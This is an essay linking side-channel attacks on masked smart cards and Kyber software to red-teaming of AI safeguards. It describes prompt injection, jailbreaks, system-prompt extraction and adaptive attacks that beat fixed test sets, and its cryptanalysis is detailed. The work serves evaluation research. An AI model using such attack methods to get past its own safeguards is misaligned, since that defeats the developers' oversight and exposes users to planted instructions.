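# What side-channel attacks on protected cryptography show about red-teaming AI safeguards with a fixed set of attacks

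## Side channels, masking and AI safeguards: the background

A side-channel attack recovers a secret, usually a cryptographic key, from the physical behaviour of the device that holds it. The attacker measures a side channel, such as the time the device takes to compute, the power it draws or the electromagnetic signal it gives off, instead of attacking the mathematics of the cipher. Since the late 1990s, engineers have built protections against such measurements into smart cards and other chips, and evaluators have tested the protections by attacking them. AI developers do something similar, called red-teaming. They give a model safeguards, which are measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help or obeying planted instructions, and then have people or programs try to get past them.

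Testers in both fields can try only a limited number of attacks, and they often take them from a list that existed before the defence did. A real attacker can use other attacks and may know exactly how the defence works. Cryptographic engineers have had more than 25 years to learn what passing the listed attacks shows about a defence's security against such an attacker, often by watching protected devices fail.

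### How a chip gives away its key

A cipher is sound if nobody can feasibly work out the key from the messages that go in and come out. In 1996, Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker could find the key of such a system by also measuring how long its computations take. RSA and Diffie-Hellman, two widely used public-key systems, both raise a number to a secret power and keep the remainder after dividing by a large modulus. A simple program for this goes through the secret exponent one bit at a time and does an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved.

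An attacker who knows the inputs and the first few bits of the exponent can repeat the device's work up to that point. The attacker then guesses the next bit, calculates how long that step would take for each input, and subtracts this from the measured times. The variation in the remaining times falls if the guess was right and rises if it was wrong. The attacker can reuse the same measurements for the next bit. In Kocher's experiment on an ordinary PC, 250 timings were enough to pick the right guess well over four times in five, and a mistake can be detected soon afterwards because later guesses no longer match the measured times.

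A chip's power use reveals more detail than its timing. In *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun put a small resistor in a chip's power line and recorded the current. A recording made during one cryptographic operation is called a trace. Sampling a millisecond of computation five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points. An attacker can sometimes read parts of a key directly from a single trace, because the chip executes different instructions when a key bit is 1 than when it is 0. Designers can mostly prevent this by making the chip follow the same steps whatever the key.

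Differential power analysis works without such a visible difference. The paper's example is DES, the Data Encryption Standard, whose 56-bit key feeds into eight small lookup tables in each round of the cipher, six key bits to a table. The attacker records many traces, together with the encrypted output of each run, and then tries the 64 possible values of the six key bits that enter one table in the last round. For each guess, the attacker predicts the value of one particular bit inside the chip in every run, sorts the traces into two piles by that predicted bit, averages each pile and subtracts one average from the other. If the guess is wrong, the sorting is effectively random and the difference shrinks towards zero as traces accumulate. If it is right, one pile holds the runs in which the chip handled a 1 and the other those in which it handled a 0, so a spike appears at the moment when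 the chip handled the bit. In one of the paper's examples, averaging revealed an effect of about 40 microamperes, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that point in the trace.

The measurements let the attacker check the key in small pieces, which a good cipher's inputs and outputs never do. The attacker needs 64 guesses for each of eight tables, or 512 in all, plus 256 for the remaining eight key bits. Trying every key would mean testing roughly 72 quadrillion. In 1999 a suitable sampling device cost less than $400, and the three researchers had by then extracted keys from almost 50 different products.

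### Noise, masking and order

The obvious remedy is to make the signal harder to detect by shielding the chip, choosing operations that leak less, or adding random noise and random delays. All of these leave the signal in place but raise the number of measurements an attacker needs, which is why side-channel researchers usually state the difficulty of an attack in traces, or recorded measurements. In Kocher's timing example, an attacker needs 1,000 measurements to break a device whose natural timing variation is 10 milliseconds. The number needed grows with the square of the noise, so adding random delays that vary by a second raises it to about ten million. Kocher granted that few attackers could collect that many, but still did not consider it an adequate margin by the standards of cryptography.

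A masked device splits each secret value into random parts, called shares, using fresh randomness for every run, and computes on the shares without ever reassembling the secret. Someone could hide a PIN the same way by writing a random four-digit number on one slip of paper and the difference between that number and the PIN on another. Recovering the PIN takes both slips, because each one alone is a random number.

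The two-pile attack fails against a chip that does this correctly. The chip never holds the predicted bit as a single value, so the piles have the same average whatever the attacker guesses. But the chip still processes both shares during the same run, and both affect the trace. An attacker who combines the two effects gets a quantity that again depends on the secret. The order of an attack is the number of separate leaking values it must combine. If the shares leak at the same instant, the order is instead that of the statistical moment the attacker must examine: the average for first order, the variance for second order, and so on. The two-pile attack is first-order, and the natural attack on two shares is second-order.

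A designer can respond by adding a third or fourth share. On a noisy chip, this steeply increases the number of traces an attack needs, because the attacker must multiply in another noisy measurement for each added share. The extra shares help much less on a quiet chip. A claim that a device "has masking" therefore means little without the number of shares and a rough idea of how noisy the device is.

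In the first published work on power analysis, Kocher and colleagues already described high-order attacks, which combine several samples from within a trace, and warned that these could defeat many countermeasures. They also reported that several vulnerable products had passed reviews that used "naïve data processing methods", in which the reviewers did not compensate for random timing as an attacker would. They advised that evaluators should be able to switch the random timing off during a review.

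### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and three kinds of safeguard

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that answers written requests and, increasingly, carries out tasks with software tools. Attacks on it fall into two groups, depending on who the victim is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, usually to get harmful content. In a prompt injection, someone else works against the user by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a document. The model follows these instructions when it reads the text on the user's behalf, and may send off private files.

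The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls the planted kind *indirect* prompt injection. It also uses the term *direct* prompt injection for cases where the user types in instructions that override the developer's. From here on, "prompt injection" means only the planted kind.

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction. Developers begin every conversation with a system prompt, which tells the model what it is for and what to refuse. Some defences against prompt injection are also instructions: they mark off one part of the text from another, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted document so that the model still follows it. Training changes the model itself. A developer can reward a model for refusing harmful requests, or train it on examples of known attacks in the hope that it will learn to resist unknown ones. Filters are separate programs that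 inspect the model's inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous.

Most large developers combine these. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual arrangement as a model trained to refuse, with filters on its inputs and outputs and some form of tracking after release. One layer may catch what another lets through, so combining them helps up to a point. The second update of the International AI Safety Report (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that prompt injections were succeeding less often than before, but that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

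The number of attempts, ten, matters as much as the 50 percent success rate. An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that work or the share of target tasks on which an attack works, and the two can differ widely. If the ten attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50 percent chance of at least one success would mean about a 7 percent chance for each attempt. A tester who allowed one attempt per task would then report 7 percent for the same safeguard. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failure, so this calculation is only a rough guide. It does suggest that the number of attempts matters for safeguards somewhat as the number of traces matters for chips, though this is an inference that the safety report does not draw.

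### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack set is a list of attacks chosen before the defence is tested and not changed in response to it. For language models, it is typically a published collection of prompts. Nasr and colleagues point out that these prompts were included because they worked against some earlier model at the time of publication. They say researchers keep using such sets because automated attacks on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, while skilled human attackers, who often do better, are expensive to hire in numbers. A fixed set takes little time or money to run, and anyone can rerun it later and compare the results.

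Resisting a fixed set of attacks does not show that a defence is secure. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is about image classifiers, but its argument is general. Existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences, so there is a good chance that they will work badly against a new one for reasons unrelated to its strength. Carlini and colleagues therefore call resisting them "necessary but not sufficient". A defence has to hold against every attack its designers claim to stop, and no finite number of failed attacks can establish that. More testing of the same sort does not solve the problem. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure, while an attacker looking for one does not choose inputs at random.

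The alternative is an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one constructed after the defence has been fully specified. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the limits set out in advance. If the defence changes after the test, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and somebody has to attack the new version. The same paper recommends running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. If ten attacks each succeed on a different tenth of the test items, the success rate is 10 percent when averaged over the attacks but 100 percent when scored this way.

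"Adaptive" also has another meaning, and the two get mixed up. *Adaptive Chosen-Message Side-Channel Attacks*, by Veyrat-Charvillon and Standaert, uses the word for an attacker who chooses the next message to send to the chip based on earlier measurements. After each measurement, the attacker has a probability for every candidate piece of the key and picks the message whose measurement should narrow the candidates down most. In all the paper's simulations, this raised the success rate for a given number of messages, against both masked and unprotected implementations. But the procedure isn't designed around any defence. Conversely, someone can design a second-order attack specifically to defeat two-share masking and then run it on random messages, without using earlier measurements to choose them.

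In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) use separate terms for two kinds of attack. An *adapted* attack draws on knowledge of how the defence works and has the means to get round it. A *self-adaptive* attack adjusts itself according to how the target responds. They compare an attack to a machine with knobs. One skill is inventing a new knob, which they thought nobody could yet automate, and another is finding the best setting for the existing knobs. They want evaluators to use both, since a strong attacker would. A fixed set of attacks allows neither. In what follows, an adaptive attack is one that somebody designed or revised in response to the particular defence, whether or not it also chooses its queries as it goes.

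### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual reason for assuming that the attacker knows the defence goes back to 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second was that the system could be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version, that security must rest on the choice of key alone and everything else should be treated as public knowledge.

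The principle permits only certain kinds of secret. Carlini and colleagues, who apply it to machine learning, require that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible to extract by querying the system. A cryptographic key is supposed to meet both conditions, and a side-channel attack breaks the second. A hidden system prompt meets the second condition less well. Developers can rewrite it in minutes, but NIST lists prompt extraction, the theft of these instructions, among the standard attacks on language models. A safeguard that works only while its wording stays hidden is therefore unreliable.

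Many real attackers know less than this, but they tend to learn more over time. If a tester assumes an attacker who knows little, the result depends on that lack of knowledge as well as on the strength of the defence.

### The nine cases

Five of the following cases come from cryptography and four from AI. Each has a public record of what the designers or developers were defending, how somebody tested it and what further or stronger testing found. Two of them, the certification tests for chips and the tests that put a price on defeating an AI safeguard, concern methods of testing more than any single defence. The selection leans towards failures, because researchers write papers about defences they have broken and seldom about those they failed to break. The cases can therefore illustrate how a test misses an attack, but they are no basis for estimating what share of tests do.

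The same questions apply to each: what the first test covered, which attacks the testers left out, and who found the gap (the designers, a paid evaluator, or a stranger with the published description). What the designers had promised also matters. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack which exceeds the limits a defence's designers set for the attacker is useful research but does not break the defence. Several disputes in both fields are about whether an attack stayed within those limits.

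The last question is how many traces and queries, and how much time and money, the successful attack needed. The sources disagree about what to do with the answer. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set these resources aside. They ask whether a defence works at all, and would not call it secure in the cryptographer's sense if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in a day. But a chip designer, or a company deciding whether to release a model, may use a defence solely to make an attack take a year instead of an hour.

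## Masked smart cards and second-order power analysis

Messerges (2000), in *Using Second-Order Power Analysis to Attack DPA Resistant Software*, started with a small routine that first-order analysis could break. He masked it so that first-order analysis failed, then recovered the key with a second-order attack. He did this on a real smart card, the ST16 made by STMicroelectronics, and thought his paper was probably the first documented analysis of an actual second-order attack.

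Kocher and colleagues had included higher-order attacks in their announcement of power analysis two years earlier, in June 1998. They thought these attacks were mainly of interest to designers and researchers, since they knew of no system that was vulnerable to a higher-order attack but not to an ordinary one. They did not believe that any smart card then on the market could resist their methods, so an attacker had no reason to try anything harder.

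By 2000, researchers had published ways to mask DES and the candidates for its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). They knew that splitting a secret in two left it open to a second-order attack, but many considered such attacks more difficult. Daemen, Peeters and Van Assche, whom Messerges cites, expected them to require more complex analysis, more memory and more measurements. This was reasonable, but they gave no figure from a real masked card. Although everyone who had read the original work knew about the attack, there was a gap in what people had tested.

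### The ST16 experiment

The routine performs "whitening", the first step in some ciphers, which combines the input with a secret key by XOR. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Messerges had found that the power drawn by many smart-card processors of the time rose slightly, and roughly linearly, with the number of 1s in the data they were handling.

A version of the two-pile attack breaks the unmasked routine. The attacker chooses the inputs, setting one bit to 0 in one batch of runs and to 1 in the other. If the corresponding key bit is 0, XOR leaves the input bit unchanged, so the eight-bit result contains on average 3.5 ones in the first batch and 4.5 in the second. If the key bit is 1, XOR flips the input bit and the averages swap, so the sign of the difference in power gives the key bit. Fewer than 50 traces were enough for every bit of the byte that Messerges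 attacked.

In the masked version, the card generates a random byte, the mask, and combines it with the input before using the key. The result is random whatever the key is, so the difference between the batches disappears. But the card has also handled the mask itself a moment earlier. The mask and the result agree at a given bit position only if the input bit and the key bit there are equal. If those bits differ, the gap between the numbers of 1s in the mask and the result is slightly larger on average. Messerges measured the power at both moments, took the absolute difference between the two readings, and compared its average across the batches.

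This recovered most of the bits with fewer than 50 traces, as before, though the slowest bit in the published example needed about 2,500. The second-order results generally settled more slowly and more erratically, but Messerges was surprised that some bits were recovered almost as fast as they had been without the mask. The equipment was a PC, an oscilloscope and a card reader with an 18-ohm resistor added.

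Messerges made one large assumption in the attacker's favor, that the attacker knew exactly which two moments to measure. A first-order attack doesn't require this knowledge, since a computer can check every point in the trace. It matters a good deal for a second-order attack, and Messerges suggested that keeping the details of an implementation secret could be a very effective protection. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, however, designers should not rely on such secrecy. He also stressed that the trace counts held only for this implementation on this card. The experiment shows that a second-order attack on a masked card can succeed with few traces, but it tested only a whitening step on one processor, so it provides little evidence of how many traces such attacks usually need.

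### One masked bit

A one-bit example shows why the attack works and when masking makes it difficult. To protect a secret bit *b*, the chip picks a random bit *m* and handles two shares, *m* and *b* XOR *m*. Suppose the measurement of each share is its value, 0 or 1, plus random noise with mean zero and variance *s*.

Whatever *b* is, each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each measurement averages 1/2 and a first-order attack reveals nothing about *b*. A second-order attack subtracts 1/2 from both measurements, which leaves each share contributing either +1/2 or −1/2, and multiplies the results. The shares' contributions multiply to +1/4 if *b* is 0, because the shares are equal, and to −1/4 if *b* is 1, because they are opposite. The noise averages out over many runs, so the average product reveals *b*.

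Multiplying the measurements also multiplies their noise, which is a drawback for the attacker. With *d* shares, the attacker multiplies *d* centred measurements, and the product's average differs by (1/2)^(*d*−1) between *b* = 0 and *b* = 1. Each centred measurement has a mean square of *s* + 1/4, so the product has a mean square of (*s* + 1/4)^*d*. Subtracting the square of the product's average leaves a variance of (*s* + 1/4)^*d* − (1/4)^*d*.

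The number of traces an attack needs is proportional to this variance divided by the square of the difference in averages. The table gives twice that ratio, which is how many traces each of two piles needs for the true difference between their averages to equal the typical random error in measuring it.

| Shares | Noise variance 10 | Noise variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no masking) | 20 | 0.20 |
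| 2 | 840 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 34,460 | 0.87 |

These trace counts are relative, since an attacker can't record a fraction of a trace. To make the difference four times its random error, an attacker would need 16 times as many. On the noisy chip, that is 320 traces without masking, about 13,400 with two shares and about 551,000 with three. On the quiet chip, it is roughly 3, 8 and 14.

Each added share makes the attack about 41 times harder on the noisy chip and about twice as hard on the quiet one. As the number of shares grows, this factor approaches 4*s* + 1, where *s* is the noise variance. The limit is 41 for the noisy chip (*s* = 10) but only 1.4 for the quiet one (*s* = 0.1). Adding a share to a quiet chip therefore takes more computation, memory and random numbers but provides very little extra protection.

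Masking is well worth its overhead on a noisy chip, and designers don't have to infer this from failed attacks. In *Towards Sound Approaches to Counteract Power-Analysis Attacks* (1999), Chari, Jutla and colleagues proved that the effort of attacking a secret split into shares grows exponentially with the number of shares. They assumed that every share leaks with random noise, and derived a minimum number of observations needed to tell a secret 0 from a secret 1. This minimum applies even to attacks nobody has thought of yet, which a list of attacks cannot cover. But it holds only if the chip meets the assumptions and has enough noise.

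In *The World is Not Enough* (2010), Standaert, Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues studied how much noise masking needs to be effective. They simulated attacks on a masked lookup table from AES with two, three and four shares, at noise levels spanning several orders of magnitude. Using more than two shares added negligible security when there was little noise, but with enough noise, the number of measurements an attack needed rose exponentially with the number of shares, as they expected from the 1999 proof.

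They also found that no single attack reliably measured a masked chip's security. An attacker can combine two leakages by multiplying them, taking their absolute difference as Messerges did, or adding them. In simulations where the attacker had a perfect statistical model of the chip, adding or subtracting worked better than multiplying at low noise but worse at high noise. Some statistical tools can extract a good deal of information from the sum, but correlation, the most common one, extracts none because the sum's average is the same for every secret. An evaluator who added the leakages and ran only a correlation attack would have found no weakness in a chip that was leaking.

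Experiments on a masked DES program in an eight-bit Atmel microcontroller, at two noise levels, confirmed this. Extra noise badly weakened some of the attacks and barely affected others. Standaert and colleagues concluded that an evaluator should first estimate how much information the device leaks to the best possible attacker, and then test how well particular attacks exploit it. For unprotected devices, earlier work had shown that the popular attacks need about the same number of traces when they use the same leakage model, so testing with one of them was defensible, but this equivalence does not hold for masked devices.

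### What the attack costs on real devices

The one-bit example, like Messerges's experiment, leaves out the search for the right moments. A trace of 5,000 points contains about 12.5 million pairs, and an attacker who knows nothing about the program may have to test them all. In *Towards Efficient Second-Order Power Analysis* (2004), Waddle and Wagner looked for ways to avoid testing every pair that would take hardly more computing time than a first-order attack.

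Their first method applies when the chip handles both shares at the same moment, as in a circuit that processes them in parallel. Equal shares then both raise the power or both lower it, while the effects of opposite shares cancel out. The average power is the same in both cases but the spread differs, so the attacker squares every measurement and proceeds as in a first-order attack. A variant works if the shares leak at different moments but the attacker knows the interval between them. The second method makes no assumption about timing. It compares each trace with shifted copies of itself, using the fast Fourier transform to cover every possible interval at once.

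This saving in computing time requires more traces, because the comparison also includes the noise from every irrelevant point. Waddle and Wagner calculated these requirements from formulas and did not attack a device. If the signal is a tenth the size of the noise and each trace has 1,000 points, their formulas imply that the general method needs about 1,900 times as many traces as the method for simultaneous shares. They expected the general method to be practical only for short traces with a strong signal, but thought it could help an attacker guess the interval and then complete the attack with the variant that needs fewer traces.

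A year later Peeters, Standaert and colleagues, in *Improved Higher-Order Side-Channel Attacks with FPGA experiments*, attacked hardware that processed both shares at the same time. They set up an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture, with eight masked lookup tables working in parallel, so that the seven tables they were not attacking added noise to the measurements of the eighth. They calculated the full distribution of power readings that each possible secret value would produce, then looked for the key that made the recorded readings most likely. Squaring the measurements, by contrast, uses only their spread.

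The correct key stood out after about 12,000 traces, compared with about 4,000 in a simulation without measurement noise. Three of the same four researchers had previously needed about 130,000 traces for a similar design with only one lookup table. The new target was if anything harder, but a better use of the same kind of measurement cut the number of traces to less than a tenth. A published trace count is therefore only an upper limit on how many traces an attack needs. Peeters and colleagues also estimated that about 50 simulated traces would break an eight-bit processor, where Messerges had needed 2,500 real ones for the slowest bit, but the simulated figure leaves out measurement noise.

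The new attack was sensitive to estimation errors, which its trace count does not reflect. The researchers needed to estimate how much power the chip used for each bit that changed, so they measured a second device. An error in the estimated averages could make a wrong key look most likely. They reported that they could also estimate the necessary values with machine learning, without a second device.

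Unlike these two studies, *Attacking State-of-the-Art Software Countermeasures* (Tillich and Herbst, 2008), from Graz University of Technology, dealt with a complete cipher on a protected smart card. The card ran AES with masking and shuffling, which processes the 16 bytes of the cipher's internal state in a random order. Any given byte could be processed at any of 16 moments, and the attacker did not know which.

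The researchers collected 500,000 traces over 134 hours and tried three attacks that earlier work had proposed but evaluated only with estimates and simplified simulations. The best one combined the mask with the masked value at each of the 16 possible moments and added up the results. By a standard rule of thumb, it needed about 50,000 traces. When the researchers added traces to the calculation gradually, the correct key emerged at about 65,000. An unprotected version could normally be broken with 100 traces, so the defences raised the number needed several hundredfold. At the laboratory's rate of roughly one trace a second, recording 50,000 took about 13 hours.

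An attack that kept only the traces in which the mask seemed to contain many 1s needed about 305,000 traces. The remaining attack performed the same operations as the best one in the opposite order, adding up the 16 moments before combining them with the mask, and failed even with all 500,000 traces. If it had been the only second-order attack on the evaluators' list, they could have reported that the card withstood 500,000 traces, ten times as many as the best attack needed to break it.

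Masking and shuffling both contributed to the several-hundredfold increase. When Tillich and Herbst reduced the shuffling, the correlation between the best attack's predictions and the traces rose from 0.024 with full shuffling to 0.125 with none. The number of traces needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so an attack on masking without shuffling would have needed around 1,800 traces, or about 18 times the unprotected figure. Tillich and Herbst do not make this rough estimate, but it suggests that shuffling provided at least as much of the protection as masking.

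Adding shares instead was hardly practical on such a card. Their protected AES took under 12,000 clock cycles, while a published scheme meant to resist second-order attacks took about 200,000. Other researchers had already shown that third-order attacks could break that scheme however many shares it used, which made it an early example of a masking scheme that was less secure than claimed.

Tillich and Herbst had information that a thief with a stolen card would not have. Their computer sent the random masks to the card along with each input, and they used known values to find the right moments in the traces. They argued that an attacker could succeed without this information, because with one point per clock cycle there were only about 3.2 million combinations of positions to try. They also called their hundredfold increase an upper limit on the protection gained, since a better attack might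 need fewer traces.

### Masked Kyber768

More than 25 years after Messerges's experiment, the same weakness appeared in software for Kyber, a method for two computers to agree on a shared key. Kyber is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, and NIST has standardised it under the name ML-KEM. One version, Kyber768, has a secret key made up of many numbers, called coefficients, each between 0 and 3,328.

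In *First-Order Masked Kyber on ARM Cortex-M4*, Heinz, Kannwischer and colleagues (2022) published a masked version of Kyber for a common type of small processor. They checked it on 100,000 traces with a leakage test, which looks for a statistical dependence between the measurements and the data without trying to recover the key. They claimed protection against first-order attacks only.

*A Second-Order Side-Channel Attack on Masked Kyber768* describes a second-order attack by Ledger Donjon, the security team at Ledger, which makes hardware wallets for cryptocurrency. The team ran the masked software on an STM32F4 microcontroller and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emission with a probe. The software splits each secret coefficient into two random numbers, called shares, that add up to it modulo 3,329. It multiplies each share by a number the attacker knows, in two separate operations,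 so every run yields two stretches of signal, one for each share.

To look for leakage, the team captured 100,000 runs and sorted them by a value computed from the whole secret coefficient. The average signal did not depend on that value at any point, so the masking worked as its designers had promised. Sorting the same runs by the value of each share gave clear peaks in both stretches. The chip was therefore leaking each share at a well-defined moment, and a second-order attack could combine those leaks.

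The obvious way of combining them failed. Against the unprotected software, the team had predicted the signal from the number of 1s in the product of the secret coefficient and the known number. When the team used this prediction for the combined signal of the two shares, it could not distinguish the leakage from noise, even at the right pair of moments. Two runs with the same number of 1s in that product can have different expected combined signals, so sorting by that number grouped runs that should have been separated. The prediction could also give a false alarm. If the known number is zero, the product is zero for every secret, and leakage of the known number itself could then produce a peak unrelated to the key.

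The team recovered the leakage by calculating, for each candidate coefficient, how the signals of the two shares should vary together on average over all possible masks. With this prediction and the right two points in time, the correct coefficient ranked above the other 3,328 candidates after about 200 traces. Ledger's *The Hidden Risk of Side-Channel Attacks on Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that 40 traces were enough against an unprotected version.

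By those two figures, the attack needed five times as many traces with masking, a far smaller increase than on the Graz card. The comparison is rough because the 200 traces cover the recovery of one coefficient after the team had found the two moments, and leave out the 100,000 runs of preparation. An attacker who can prepare on their own identical device needs only the 200 traces from the victim, but without such a device the search is harder. The software also sent a separate trigger signal at the start of each of the two multiplications, which made the recordings easy to line up. Ledger Donjon concludes that masking adds real difficulty but should be combined with shuffling and random timing, much as the Graz researchers had done in 2008.

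The claim by Heinz and colleagues still stands, since it covered only first-order attacks and held up when Ledger checked it. But a buyer who hears "masked, and tested with 100,000 traces" may mistake the large number for a measure of strength. A first-order test never combines the two shares, so even ten million traces would not have revealed the attack that succeeded with 200.

Ben El Haj Soulami, Connan and Duquesne (2026), in *Full Secret Key Recovery of First-order Masked Crystals-Kyber implementation*, attacked a different masked version of Kyber in simulation, under what they describe as very noisy conditions. They sent the device several specially chosen messages and combined the information leaked by each. The two Ledger researchers, Magazin and Abdellatif (2026), also published their recordings in *Open EM Side-Channel Dataset for ML-KEM (Kyber) Implementations*. The dataset has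 200,000 traces for each of three versions of the software, including the masked one, so anyone with a new way of combining the shares can test it on these measurements.

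## Masking schemes whose security claims failed

*Higher Order Masking of the AES* (Schramm and Paar, 2006) described a way to mask AES with any number of shares, so that a designer could choose the order of attack to resist. *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of a Higher Order Masking Scheme* (Coron, Prouff and Rivain, 2007) showed that an attacker who combines three values can break the scheme, however many shares it uses.

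### A lookup table with reused masks

AES repeatedly replaces each byte of its working data with an entry from a fixed 256-entry table called the S-box. To mask this step, the chip has to look up the entry for a secret byte *Y* without ever handling *Y* itself. In Schramm and Paar's scheme, the chip holds *d* random bytes, called masks, and a masked byte equal to *Y* XOR *M*, where *M* is the XOR of all the masks.

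For each lookup, the chip makes a scrambled copy of the S-box. Entry *x* of the copy is the original entry at position *x* XOR *M*, XORed with *N*, the combination of *d* fresh output masks. Looking up the masked byte in this copy gives the S-box output for *Y*, masked by *N*. The chip makes the copy in *d* passes, each applying one input mask and one output mask, so it never handles *M* or *N* directly. Since *Y* is split into *d* + 1 shares, an attacker should have to combine *d* + 1 leaks.

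However, all 256 entries of the finished copy are masked with the same *N*. XORing any two of them cancels *N*, no matter how many masks went into it, and leaves a number that depends only on *M*. For the AES table, at most four values of *M* could produce that number. XORing each of them with the masked byte gives the attacker at most four candidates for *Y*. The masked byte and two table entries therefore reveal almost seven of the eight bits of *Y*, whatever the value of *d*. So few values of *M* are possible because the designers of AES chose a table that resists differential cryptanalysis, a mathematical attack on ciphers. A table with less resistance to that attack would reveal less about *Y* here.

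Schramm and Paar also proposed a faster version. The basic scheme makes *d* passes for each of the 160 lookups in an AES encryption. The faster one makes *d* passes for the first lookup, then updates the previous table in a single pass for each of the others, for a total of *d* + 159. For each update, the chip computes the XOR of all the old and new input masks. An attacker who XORs that value with the old and new masked bytes gets the XOR of the two secret bytes, again from three values. In the first round, this gives the XOR of two key bytes. Repeating the attack for the 15 pairs of neighbouring bytes leaves only eight bits of the 128-bit key to guess.

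Coron and colleagues simulated the attacks at the noise level Schramm and Paar had used in their experiments, and counted the measurements needed to succeed half the time. Attacking an unprotected implementation took 100 measurements. Attacks that multiplied the three leaks or took their differences needed six million against the basic scheme and 100,000 against the faster one. An attacker who had first studied an identical device, with full knowledge of its keys and masks, needed only 2,000 against the basic scheme and 1,000 against the faster one. Coron and colleagues warned that such an attacker might not need these flaws. Because none of the three values gets harder to read as *d* grows, the figures would be the same for a chip with 30 masks.

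A tester could have combined the shares of *Y* in every possible way, up to order *d*, and found nothing, because the leak came from the preparation of the table. Someone had to read the design to see which three values to combine. Coron and colleagues accepted that the scheme with *d* = 2 could still stop second-order attacks, but wanted designers of future schemes to prove resistance to power analysis as they would any other security property.

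### Glitches

A masked circuit with a security proof can still leak if the proof leaves out something the chip does. The wires in a chip draw power mainly when they switch between 0 and 1, and early models of masked circuits assumed that each wire switches at most once per clock cycle. Mangard, Popp and Gammel (2005) pointed out in *Side-Channel Leakage of Masked CMOS Gates* that this assumption is usually false. Signals reach a logic gate by paths of different lengths, so the gate may switch when the first signal arrives and again when the next one does. These brief unintended changes, called glitches, spread to later gates.

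A masked AND gate, for instance, receives two secret bits *a* and *b*, each split into a masked bit and a mask, plus a fifth bit that masks the output. Suppose the mask of *a* arrives last and differs from its value in the previous cycle. The output then flips if *b* is 1 and stays the same if *b* is 0. Flipping the output draws extra power, so the average power depends on *b*, and a first-order attack can detect this dependence.

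Mangard, Popp and Gammel tested all 1,024 combinations of changes in the five inputs of a masked gate. The average energy did not depend on the secret bits when the inputs arrived together, as earlier proofs had said, but it depended on at least one of them for every other order of arrival. Better random numbers would not have helped, because the analysis already assumed fresh masks for every gate in every cycle, which few commercial chips can supply. They also simulated two published designs, one of which Messerges and two colleagues had patented in 2001. In the simple cases they tried, masking reduced the signal by little more than half, and they noted that a designer could get the same protection with fewer resources by adding noise.

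Later in 2005, *Successfully Attacking Masked AES Hardware Implementations*, by Mangard, Pramstaller and Oswald, reported attacks on a real chip built for the purpose, with one unmasked AES circuit and two masked ones. All three had helped design one of the masking schemes, which came with a proof that every intermediate value was independent of the data being encrypted. The other was a 2001 scheme by Akkar and Giraud.

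They first attacked the registers, which store values between clock cycles and switch only once per cycle. They then attacked the gates that compute the S-box, using a simulation of the circuit to predict how many times its wires would switch for each input. The table gives the number of traces each attack needed.

| Target | Unmasked | The researchers' own scheme | Akkar and Giraud's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
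| Registers | 120,000 | failed with 1,000,000 | failed with 1,000,000 |
| S-box gates | 25,000 | 30,000 | 130,000 |

Attacking the scheme that had a security proof took only a fifth more traces than attacking an unmasked circuit. When the simulation was repeated without signal delays, and therefore without glitches, the dependence on the data disappeared. The proof was correct about the values that the algorithm computes, but glitches made the circuit produce other temporary values that the proof did not cover.

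The researchers had also tried simpler predictions, such as the number of 1s in the S-box output. These failed against both masked circuits with a million traces, but most also failed against the unmasked circuit, so the failures were no evidence that masking worked. The successful attack was still first-order, but it used a different model of the chip's power use, which the researchers took from the detailed circuit plan. They acknowledged that someone attacking a commercial product would not usually have this plan. Mangard and Schramm later compared three attacks on masked AES hardware and concluded that glitches were the biggest practical threat to it.

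### The same measurements, analysed differently

In *Slicing Up a Perfect Hardware Masking Scheme* (2008), Chen and Schaumont attacked the same provably masked S-box without using glitches. They simulated it with every possible combination of inputs and masks, using the number of wires carrying a 1 to represent power consumption. Over all the samples, this number was uncorrelated with the secret data, so an ordinary attack failed.

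The circuit's power consumption was correlated with the mask, however. Designers had considered this harmless because the mask is random and tells an attacker nothing about the key. But when few wires carried a 1, the mask bits were more likely to be 0. Chen and Schaumont kept only the samples with a power of 200 or less, assumed that the mask was zero in each, and ran an ordinary correlation attack on those samples. The correct key byte had the highest correlation, at 0.166, though three wrong ones came close at 0.143 to 0.148. They describe the result as a reduction from 256 candidates to four.

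This was a logic-level simulation, and they left a test on a real circuit for later. They class their attack as higher-order, so it doesn't contradict the claim that average power doesn't depend on the data. A tester who looked only at that average could have collected any number of samples without finding the weakness, even though the samples contained evidence of it.

### Neural networks against six shares

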